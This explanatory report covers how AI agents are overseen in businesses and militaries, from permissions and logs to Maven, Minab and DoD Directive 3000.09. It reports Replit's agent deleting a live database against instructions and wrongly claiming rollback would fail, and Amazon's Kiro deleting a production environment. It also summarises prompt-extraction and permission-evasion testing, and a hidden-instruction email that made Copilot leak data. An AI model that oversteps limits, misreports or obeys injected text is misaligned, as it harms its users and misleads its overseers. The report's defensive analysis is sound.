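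Permissions need testing as much as the agent does. Knovel Engineering, an AI consultancy, tested an agent that answers questions about the business of City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company. The testers used seven accounts with different access rights and covered four areas of the business. For example, they used an account limited to property to ask a series of questions leading up to a hotel's revenue, then compared the reply with what an authorised user got. They also gave the agent partly correct versions of its own hidden instructions to see whether it would complete them. A test that asked for the revenue once would have tried neither method.

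The log should let an investigator reconstruct the payment. Cheng and colleagues would record changes in the agent's state, its actions, its decisions and referrals, and what people did in response. Darapaneni and colleagues want separate entries for what the model wrote, what the agent decided and what happened, since these can differ. For the $4,000 payment, the log would hold the version of the invoice the agent read, the results of the policy check, the clerk's name and the bank's reference number.

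A log does not prevent anything by itself, and it can mislead. IMDA points out that the reasons a model gives for an action may not be the real causes. An investigator should therefore trust the record of tool calls over the agent's explanation. An agent that can edit its own log can erase the evidence. Agents also produce more records than anyone will read, so the company needs automatic alerts for events such as repeated attempts to open a forbidden file.

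Rollback means returning a system to an earlier state. It depends on backups that the agent can't reach, and it can't bring back money that has left the company.

Companies can be too quick to call an action reversible. Dayos, a business software company, replaced its IT help desk system with an agent and sorted requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, including password resets and access requests, go to the agent with no engineer involved, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. Dayos classes all these actions as fully reversible, but if the agent gives someone access to the wrong folder, that person may have had two weeks to read it, which removing the access can't undo. The agent also asks the user to confirm each solution, but this is little protection when the user wants the access.

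The last control is a way to stop the agent. It should cut off the agent's credentials and tools, because a malfunctioning model may ignore an instruction to stop. The company also has to decide what happens to queued payments and half-finished jobs. Stopping the agent is of little use if nobody can do its work afterwards. IMDA warns that staff may forget how to do a process by hand once agents take it over, so the clerks should probably still process some invoices themselves.

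### Failures in ordinary use

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. The agent had permission to change the application's live database, and Lemkin's instruction to make no changes existed only as text in the conversation. The agent deleted the database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies, and then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work. He tried one anyway and recovered the data.

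The missing controls were a separate test database and a software-enforced ban. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, and the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones. It also worked on a mode that lets the agent discuss plans without changing anything. Lemkin's experience is a good reason not to rely on an agent to judge whether its own mistake can be undone.

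In February 2026, the Financial Times reported another case, an outage at Amazon's cloud business the previous December. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a live system, and it chose to delete and rebuild the environment. The outage lasted 13 hours in part of mainland China and affected a service that customers use to track their cloud spending.

Amazon blamed human error, because the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected, and argued that any tool could have caused the same outage. Amazon is probably right, but its explanation supports giving agents their own, narrower permissions. An agent may use access that a person might leave unused, for example by deleting everything because that is the shortest way to finish a job. Amazon's fixes included requiring a second person's review before anyone gets access to live systems.

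Even an AI tool that takes no actions can cause a loss if it reads untrusted text. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using an employee's emails and files. An attacker could send the employee an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot might later pass internal information to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything. Copilot was allowed to read both the attacker's email and the company's files, but it had no reliable barrier between them and no effective block on sending data out. Microsoft fixed the flaw and knew of no affected customers.

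### What the rules ask

Singapore's framework is the most specific of the three main sets of rules and guidance. The government launched it at Davos in January 2026, and IMDA published version 1.5 in May after feedback from more than 60 companies, with a further update on 5 June. Under the framework, organisations should limit risks before deployment, make named people accountable, apply technical controls and prepare the people who will use the agents. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

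The American work is at an earlier stage. National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) reports that NIST launched the initiative on 17 February 2026. Booth and colleagues propose to adapt existing standards to agents, including OAuth, which lets a person give software limited access to an account without sharing a password. The project would produce a practical guide with working examples built from commercial products.

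The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NIST followed it with a blog post on 27 October (Booth, 2026, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*). In November it issued a draft classification of attacks on AI systems and defences against them (Hamin, 2026, *Adversarial Machine Learning*). None of this binds companies, but the law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks often influence regulators and buyers, especially in finance. The identity project also leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources. If the box supplier uses its own agent to dispute an invoice, the manufacturer will have little guidance on how to check that agent.

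The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its rules on human oversight don't apply yet. They cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that analyse CVs, mark school exams or assess loan applications (Euronews, 2025). The rules were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The new date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For other high-risk systems, mainly those built into regulated products, the rules will apply from 2028.

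Article 14 of the Act will require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay alert to automation bias, override or reverse the system's output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 will require the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

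Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally doesn't require a person to approve each action. A human on the loop can satisfy it if that person can understand what the system is doing and intervene. But the article sets no maximum workload, so a company could name a competent overseer and still give that person more cases than anyone could follow. The Act's high-risk rules would cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but normally not one at the same company that only pays suppliers.

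### Who answers for the payment

If the agent pays the $4,000 into a fraudster's account with the clerk's approval, the supplier still hasn't been paid, and the manufacturer can't avoid paying it by blaming the agent. The manufacturer will normally have to pay again and then try to recover the first payment.

A Canadian tribunal rejected an argument of that kind in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had given a passenger, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about refunds on bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. The case was a small claim about a chatbot's advice, and courts elsewhere don't have to follow it. A company seems, if anything, more clearly responsible for an agent that makes payments on its instructions,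 because it chose to give the agent that power.

The manufacturer may have a claim against the vendor, for example if the vendor promised that its software would compare bank details with those on file and the software didn't. But the manufacturer may recover little if the contract excludes such losses. IMDA therefore advises companies to agree terms on security, performance and data protection in the contract, and to ask for logs of what the agent did. If the vendor won't provide enough information or control, IMDA suggests giving the agent less access or choosing another product. The drug company MSD, for example, confines agents that come with a vendor's software to that vendor's own system by default.

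An employer generally answers to outsiders for mistakes that employees make in the course of their work, but it can still discipline the clerk who approved a payment. Whether that is fair depends on what the clerk could have noticed. If the request showed a changed account number and the clerk had time to phone the supplier, the clerk shares the blame. If it showed only an amount and an approval button, most of the blame belongs to whoever designed the process. At PwC Singapore, where agents draft internal reports, a named business owner answers for how the firm uses the agents, the technical team maintains the safeguards, and staff check each draft before relying on it.

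### How many companies have reached this stage

Surveys show that many companies use agents, but provide much less information about what those agents are allowed to do. The 40% of large-company respondents in the McKinsey survey who reported "scaling" agents could have meant an agent that pays bills on its own or one that asks for approval before every step.

There is even less information about controls. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries in August and September 2025. Only about one in five said their company had a mature model for governing autonomous agents, although nearly three-quarters expected to be using agents at least moderately within two years. Respondents rated their own companies, and the figure doesn't show how many companies could list all their agents or stop one quickly. The survey also predates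 much of the growth in 2026.

IMDA's case studies give a better idea of how stages coexist in practice, though IMDA chose them as good examples and the information came largely from the companies themselves. Bank of Singapore uses agents to draft memos on where customers' wealth came from, but people check the figures and make every decision. Dayos's agent handles 60% of IT requests without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for 30%, and may not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. MSD sorts its agents into five levels. It is building software to enforce its policies while agents run, and wants that software in place before it allows the highest levels.

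Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, first gave coding agents only to its own developers, for less critical systems, and barred the agents from connecting to outside tools. During that trial, it built central logging and a list of approved connections. It is now starting to extend the agents to other agencies and contractors. GovTech also found that staff were tired of constant approval requests, so it let them run agents in a restricted area of the computer where some commands need no approval.

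Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, gives its agents far more freedom. It runs 26 of them around the clock across almost every department, with access to as much company information as possible. But it gave its public agent a separate, limited set of data and had employees screen every message from outsiders before the agent saw it. The company expects to drop the screening as the agent improves. Attackers could still reach the internal agents without using the public chat if those agents read email or web pages from outside.

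## AI agents in military staffs and targeting

Permissions and spending limits restrict what an agent can do, so they are less useful in a military headquarters, where most agents only gather information and make recommendations. An officer gives the order, and the main danger is that the officer acts on a bad recommendation. Military writers call this software a decision-support system because it informs or recommends a decision but does not release a weapon.

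### GenAI.mil and the agents its users build

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil in December 2025, mainly for office work. According to Harper, the portal offers Google's Gemini and, since August 2026, ChatGPT and Grok. It produces drafts, summaries and answers, and the user decides what to do with them. Officials have used it to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*).

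Six months after the launch, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reported 1.5 million daily users. "Daily" is almost certainly a mistake, because an official counted only half a million near-daily users three months later.

Users can also build their own agents with a Google tool called Agent Designer. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, expected them to build a handful. They built more than 40,000 in the first week and have deployed over half a million since, according to Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, which Google sponsored. The Pentagon has not published tests of how often these agents are wrong, and it would struggle to run such tests. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, an intelligence security official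 calls tracking every agent's performance a major challenge.

A light check is feasible. Spending half an hour on each of 500,000 agents once a year would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 people working full time. But half an hour would reveal little about an agent's accuracy, and its owner could change it the next day. The department would do better to find the agents that can alter records or influence operations and test those properly. A senior official told Harper's conference that the department would extend commercial models to its secret and top-secret networks. That will make testing more urgent, because assistants that now summarise travel rules could then summarise intelligence reports.

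### Maven and the tools that propose targets

The Maven Smart System is much closer to combat. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to analyse drone video. Google worked on the project until its employees protested, and the software company Palantir then became the main contractor. Maven had about 20,000 users in May 2025 and more than 100,000 by September 2026.

The think tank CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how Maven works. Image-recognition software examines satellite pictures and drone video and draws a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst checks the label. Maven then places the target on a map with information from other sources. US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, was using 179 such sources in 2024. When the user selects a target, Maven ranks the aircraft or weapons that could hit it,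 based on time, distance and fuel. The user then orders the strike and watches the result in the same program. Language models, until now Anthropic's Claude, answer questions about the data, search for patterns in thousands of detections and suggest courses of action.

The best-known evidence of Maven's value comes from exercises by the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, in which a team of about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Even if better computers and communications account for part of that difference, the saving in staff is very large. But the comparison measures efficiency, not how many targets either team misidentified. CSIS also asserts that Maven speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour, but supporting that claim would require those error figures.

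In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a more agentic tool. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, are building it with the Pacific, Southern and European commands. Its scanning is supervised autonomy, but it is still a copilot for targeting, because it doesn't select or strike targets by itself and a commander makes every decision. Unlike in Maven's basic workflow, a person no longer has to look for events, so the software has more influence over which ones reach the commander. The department promises rigorous testing but has published no results.

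There is slightly more evidence for Thunderforge, a set of planning agents at the Pacific and European commands. In a test with control groups, planners who used it finished mission analysis, an early stage of planning, 36% faster, and their work was as good or better. The source is weak. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a Breaking Defense item promoting an e-book by Scale AI, a company that works on Thunderforge, and the summary doesn't name the testers or give the number of teams. Even if the result is right, it provides little evidence about targeting under fire.

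### The case for smaller staffs with more software

The strongest argument for these tools is that military staffs already collect far more data than they can analyse. In 2022, an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Drew Cukor, who led Project Maven at its start, estimated that staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. A system that shifted even some of that time from gathering to analysis would give people more time to think about each decision, unless commanders used all the time saved to make more decisions.

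Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, see potential for similar savings outside targeting. The US military takes 72 hours to plan a day of air operations, partly because staff have to match aircraft, crews, weapons and targets. Supplying ammunition to artillery units also takes a lot of coordination. The two systems they propose do not exist yet, and they expect software to be the easier part, because much of the necessary data is in slides and spreadsheets that individual units keep in their own formats.

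They also point out that large staffs with slow procedures make terrible mistakes. NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and a US aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. To judge AI advice fairly, one has to compare it with those staffs' record.

In *Beyond Linear Planning*, Liikola and Blomvall (2025) argue that planners oversimplify battles because human thinking is limited, and that groups of agents could suggest unconventional plans that a military bureaucracy would never produce. They accept that AI used mainly to filter and simplify could instead make planning more rigid. Their argument is theoretical, and they offer no trial in which agents produced a better plan.

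*Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a CSIS study by Jensen and Strohmeyer, proposes replacing today's large headquarters, whose structure dates from Napoleon's time, with small teams of officers and agents. The researchers compared three designs: Networked, Relational and Adaptive. In a 2025 article for The Conversation, Jensen wrote that they tested the designs on three problems from a war between great powers: a blockade, a campaign of missile strikes and an invasion of an island. They also tried several AI models. The Adaptive design did best. In it, officers and agents continually revise a set of options instead of completing one plan and then carrying it out.

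Such a test can show which design quickly produces good options in the researchers' scenarios, but not which staff would win, because no enemy was trying to deceive the agents or cut their links. Jensen and Strohmeyer expect China to attack US networks, and they want officers to take over if the networks fail. But 20 people cannot suddenly do by hand what used to take 2,000, so this plan conflicts with the savings in staff. The findings also call for caution because the Pentagon's AI office, which runs Maven, paid for the study, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI.

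### How advice becomes a decision

Suppose software scans 300 sites overnight and shows a commander the five it ranks highest. The commander can reject all five but has no practical way of judging the other 295, and may not notice that the list omits the option of waiting a day. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) contend that surveillance software has already narrowed the choices officers perceive before any human review begins, but they give no measurements. Liikola and Blomvall hope that software will widen those choices instead. A headquarters could test which effect occurs by recording how often its commanders choose something the software did not suggest.

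Short deadlines add to the software's influence. If a missile launcher will move in ten minutes and checking the evidence takes 20, the commander can either accept the recommendation unchecked or lose the target. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, warns that when people and machines depend on each other but work at different speeds, the technology may drive human decisions instead of supporting them. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 similarly said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

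More time helps only if the reviewer has something to check the recommendation against. A single screen that combines 179 sources saves much work, but a reviewer who sees only that screen shares the software's errors. Such a system is officially at level 3 or 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the person is free to ignore the suggestion. If the officer has neither time nor separate evidence, the system is in practice at level 5, where the officer approves what the computer selected, and automation bias makes approval even more likely.

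### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024, the magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published Yuval Abraham's investigation of Lavender, an Israeli system. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender rated people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers said the army knew that about 10% of the identifications were wrong.

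The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to verify each target independently.

If the officers' figures are right, Lavender marked about 3,700 people wrongly, and reviewing the whole list at 20 seconds per person would have taken only 206 hours. A longer review of the same kind would hardly have helped, because checking that a target is male catches errors only when the software has picked a woman. The figures come from unnamed officers, whose testimony outsiders can't check, and apply to the start of the war. They are still the most detailed public account of review time per target in any conflict.

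### The school at Minab

No comparable figure exists for the US war with Iran in 2026. Maven helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about ten times what was possible before. It supported almost all of the 13,500 strikes carried out by the time Hudson (2026) wrote *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*.

Attacking a thousand targets in a day doesn't prove that each review took seconds. If 20 reviewers had each worked two 12-hour shifts in the 48 hours before the attack, they would have had 480 hours in total, or about 29 minutes per target. Central Command could have used far more than 20 people. Whether half an hour is enough depends on what information the reviewers can see.

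On 28 February 2026, at the start of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed at least 157 people, most of them children, according to Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties. Iranian state media put the death toll at 182. Iranian broadcasts showed fragments of a Tomahawk missile at the site, and ProPublica noted that only the United States was known to have Tomahawks in that war.

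The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* describes satellite images that show the two sharing a site in 2013, but by 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance. An analyst recorded the changes in 2019. The note never reached the people choosing targets because the systems weren't connected, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The main targeting database still listed the site as military.

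Accounts of AI's part in the strike differ. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former officers and people familiar with the campaign who blamed human analysts. They said that the compound had probably been on a target list for years and that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Reviewers would have looked at the site again in the last day or two before the strike, but without older images to compare, they had little reason for doubt. Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the strike, because even an internet search would have found the school.

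By September, officials familiar with the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry were giving Bloomberg a different account, blaming outdated intelligence and a wrong classification but also compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI (Chennamkulath, *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, 2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. In October, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a human had made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026).

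These accounts are compatible. People let the record go out of date, the software may have turned it into a recommendation, and a person then approved that recommendation. The procedure always included human approval, so the approval doesn't show how much the software contributed. Claude's role is also unclear. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while a New York Times article in the Oman Observer, *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, states that Claude does not directly create targets. Outsiders can't settle either question until the Pentagon publishes its inquiry.

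Outdated targeting data caused errors before AI. When NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the targeting databases still listed the address the embassy had left three years earlier. Faster targeting makes such errors more dangerous, because a staff that attacks ten times as many targets from the same database will, all else being equal, hit ten times as many targets with outdated entries.

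Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The AI checks will help only if they draw on separate evidence, such as older images or public records. Meanwhile, the command's team for reducing civilian harm has shrunk from ten people to one (Zhang, 2026, *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*). Software may do much of the team's searching, but it lacks their authority to object to a commander's plan.

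Nobody has publicly taken responsibility for the strike. When an error passes through an analyst, a database, a program and an approving officer, each person involved can blame another part of the chain. Egypt Independent reports that the inquiry's findings reached Central Command in April, and that officials explained the delay by citing failures that went back years and involved several layers of the organisation. A UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Legal scholars, including Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, are still examining the evidence.

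### Keeping the commander in command

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires human judgment over the use of force, but it has little reach over software that only advises. Burak Oktenli, in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, argues that policy of this kind lacks a mechanism, and proposes three:

- **A check outside the model.** Separate software or hardware decides whether an action has authority, like the rules that check the invoice agent's payments.
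- **A pause that ends in inaction.** Before a serious action, the system waits for a fixed period, and it aborts if authorisation doesn't arrive.
- **Authority that depends on the target.** An agent may move a sensor by itself, but needs a person's explicit approval for a strike near protected civilian buildings.

Oktenli adds that the check should cover sequences of actions as well as single steps. The design is meant for systems that act, but it could also apply to a program like Maven that transmits strike orders. Officers are already expected to verify old targeting data against recent imagery. An external check could block the order until someone had done so and recorded the date. At Minab, that might have revealed the school.

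In the same example, the check would fail if it took its list of protected buildings from the outdated database, because it would treat the school as a base and let the strike proceed. Pausing is also risky, because a missile launcher may fire while the system waits. The length of the pause should therefore depend on the target. For example, a strike on a building that has stood in the same place for ten years can usually be delayed by an hour.

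Annett and Giordano approach the problem through the commander's role. The first part of *Losing the Loop* describes how growing autonomy changes the speed and place of human decisions. The second sets out where judgment weakens at each of five levels and what should replace it:

| Level | The system | The person | Main danger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data and makes recommendations | Decides | Too much confidence in the output | Interpret and check it |
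| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and makes predictions | Decides, relying partly on AI | Choices narrow before deliberation starts | Question the assumptions |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks | Watches and can intervene | Watching becomes passive | Fixed points for intervention and compulsory reviews |
| 4. Conditional | Selects and carries out actions within a set mission | Designs and authorises in advance | Responsibility spreads too widely | Built-in limits and clear accountability |
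| 5. High autonomy | Adapts and directs itself | Sets strategy | Nobody can say who caused an action | Testing before use and limits in doctrine |

Annett and Giordano propose a remedy called SYNTHComm, which has compulsory human checkpoints when a situation escalates, outputs that people can inspect, and auditable logs. Commanders would adjust the level to the mission and the risk. Annett and Giordano argue that danger rises when human engagement weakens, and not simply because autonomy increases. Lavender, as the officers described it, fits that view, because it was only advisory but the people reviewing its output had almost stopped judging it. SYNTHComm is still a sketch, with no thresholds for the checkpoints and no trial. Telling a busy officer to question assumptions also won't help unless the officer has time and independent evidence.

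A writer for The Cipher Brief wants contracts to require software that records why it ranked one course of action above another. Annett and Giordano had already objected, in *The Agentic Database and Military Command* (2025), that knowing which data an algorithm weighted most heavily doesn't justify using force. Both are right, because an investigator needs the record and a commander still needs a reason to use force. Such a log would be more useful if it also included the options the software left out and how long the reviewer took.

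Hudson proposes a mandatory pause, an independent audit and a public account whenever a strike causes grave civilian harm. A pause across an entire command during a war could put that command's forces at risk. A narrower rule, suspending only strikes on fixed targets whose records have the same fault, would be easier to defend and would have been feasible after Minab.

Testing before deployment is necessary too, but *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, by the Canadian peace group Project Ploughshares, warns that a model may behave well in tests and differently in use. The group also doubts that operators exercise meaningful control when they approve the output of a system nobody can follow.

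### Adjusting oversight at Army Cyber Command

US Army Cyber Command, which defends the Army's networks and attacks enemy ones, has given one of the few public accounts of how a headquarters moves agents between levels. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, described the process in October 2026 (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). Each agent has the same work role as a human and is trained for it. Staff watch the agents do routine tasks, and a governance board decides which tasks an agent may eventually do unsupervised. For now, a human is in the loop for all work, and every team of agents checks in with its human team daily.

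This is close to Nichols's recommendation to qualify agents for one task at a time. Eubank didn't say what error rate the board accepts or whether it has ever taken a task away from an agent. He said an agent can do in two days what takes a support officer six months. At that rate, an agent does about three months of an officer's work between daily check-ins, so its human team can examine the conclusions but only a small part of the work behind them.

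## Rules and experience with weapons that act under human supervision

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, covers guided missiles, armed drones and other weapons, from design through to use in combat. It expressly excludes cyber operations, so it doesn't apply to software agents that attack enemy networks. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012, and the current version dates from January 2023. According to *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023), the current version clarified the policy more than it changed it. The directive is an internal rule, so the department can rewrite it without asking Congress.

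### Three classes of weapon

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) classifies weapons by who selects the target. An *autonomous* weapon can, once activated, select and attack targets without further action by an operator. An *operator-supervised* weapon is an autonomous weapon that an operator can stop before it does unacceptable damage. A *semi-autonomous* weapon is intended to attack only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

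| Class | Who selects the target | Example | The person's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | Early versions of the Switchblade 600, a drone that could pursue its chosen target after losing its radio link | In the loop for the choice of target, but not always able to stop the final attack |
| Operator-supervised | The weapon | An air-defence battery in automatic mode | On the loop |
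| Autonomous, without supervision | The weapon | Russia's V2U drone, which reportedly finds and attacks targets without a radio link | Out of the loop |

A semi-autonomous weapon may find possible targets, track them, rank them and time the shot by itself, as long as an operator chooses which to attack. The operator may also choose a group, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) criticises the directive for leaving unclear how narrowly an operator must define the group. The directive's glossary partly addresses this by ruling out a general class of targets, or even a particular model of tank.

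In a harder case from the same article, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones search the area for individual tanks, it is debatable whether they are still attacking the group the operator selected or selecting targets themselves.

A weapon's class depends on how the military intends to use it as well as on what it can do. The Altius drones made by Anduril, a US defence company, can recognise and track targets and coordinate their attacks, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. Such a weapon could work as an autonomous weapon but is allowed to operate only as a semi-autonomous one, so a new order or software setting could change its class overnight. The directive therefore forbids commanders from using a weapon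 outside its approved mode.

Outsiders can rarely check which mode a weapon was in. A 2021 UN report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously. The manufacturer disputes this. Pentagon officials also repeatedly declined to name any weapons that had gone through the department's review for autonomous weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

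### What the directive requires

The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It never defines "appropriate". In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations explained that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon and where it operates.

The services must also test a weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. They must test it again after significant changes and show that they can reprogram it quickly if it does something unintended. Its controls must show trained operators what the weapon will do, what they have to do, and how to turn its functions on and off.

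A weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get an operator's input before continuing. Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a five-by-five-kilometre square for radars for 30 minutes. If it finds none in that time, it must stop or request an extension. If the enemy is jamming its radio, it can't send the request, so it must stop. The directive sets no maximum time or area, so the strictness of this safeguard depends on the limits the commander chooses.

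Most autonomous weapons also need two senior approvals. Before formal development begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check the design, the test plans, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and a preliminary legal review. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research, and the officials check that the tests and training have worked. A substantial change in the software, mission, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures requires a new review.

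The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or overwhelming attacks by objects such as missiles
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles against objects
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as jammers

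The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent. An exempt weapon still has to meet the requirements on testing, human judgment and the law of war. The defensive exemptions exist because a person can't approve each shot when dozens of missiles arrive within a minute.

### No general requirement for a human in the loop

The directive defines a class of weapons that attack without further human action, and sets out how to get one approved. The human judgment it requires may come before launch, when a commander decides where, when and against what to use the weapon. Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than this. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official as saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", but the text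 contains no such rule.

The official may have been describing the department's practice, which it could end without changing the directive. Just Security found no reports that the United States has deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but also no official statement that it hasn't.

The directive has even less effect on decision-support systems like Maven, because it excludes systems that are not weapons. Missile software that ranks targets for an operator is part of a semi-autonomous weapon and has to pass the tests, but a headquarters program that ranks the same targets probably doesn't, even though it may influence thousands of attacks. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would close this gap by treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

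A definition that broad might also include maps and databases. It would be simpler to keep the current definition of a weapon and apply the testing rules to any software that proposes targets. The Pentagon would then have to find out how often Maven is wrong before relying on it.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best evidence on how supervision works in combat comes from the Patriot, a US Army air-defence system. A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van where a small crew watches a screen. Its software classifies what the radar detects by speed, height and course. The system also sends a radio challenge, known as identification friend or foe, which friendly aircraft should answer with a code. In semi-automatic mode, the crew orders each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires at anything that meets its criteria for a threat unless the crew stops it.

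On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait detected a British Tornado jet returning to base. The software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the jet did not answer the electronic request to identify itself. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and fired, killing both airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams. Soon afterwards, another Patriot battery's radar locked on to a US F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the radar, but nobody was hurt.

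On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the original directive, describes what happened in *Army of None* (2018). The software was in automatic mode, but the crew had kept the launchers on standby as a precaution. When the screen falsely showed an incoming ballistic missile, a supervisor ordered the crew to make the launchers ready. Nobody ordered a shot, but once the launchers were ready, the software fired automatically.

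A British board of inquiry into the Tornado found in 2004 that the software's description of an anti-radiation missile was far too broad, because it covered models from all over the world and not just those that Iraq might have. The jet's identification equipment had probably failed. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew couldn't see the wider air traffic picture that other units had. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as it changed course.

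The board also found that the crew had completed its training, but that this training had contributed to the problem. Patriot crews learned to react fast and trust the system. They practised against generic threats and were little prepared to recognise a false alarm.

A US Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that Patriot had engaged nine ballistic missiles, at least eight of them successfully. Automation therefore protected many soldiers. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and with up to 60 Patriot batteries in the region, the system had millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. Even an error rate of one in a million would have produced several false alarms. Of the 11 targets that Patriot is known to have engaged in those weeks, two (18%) were friendly aircraft. A crew trained to expect heavy missile attacks had little idea that a false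 alarm was so likely.

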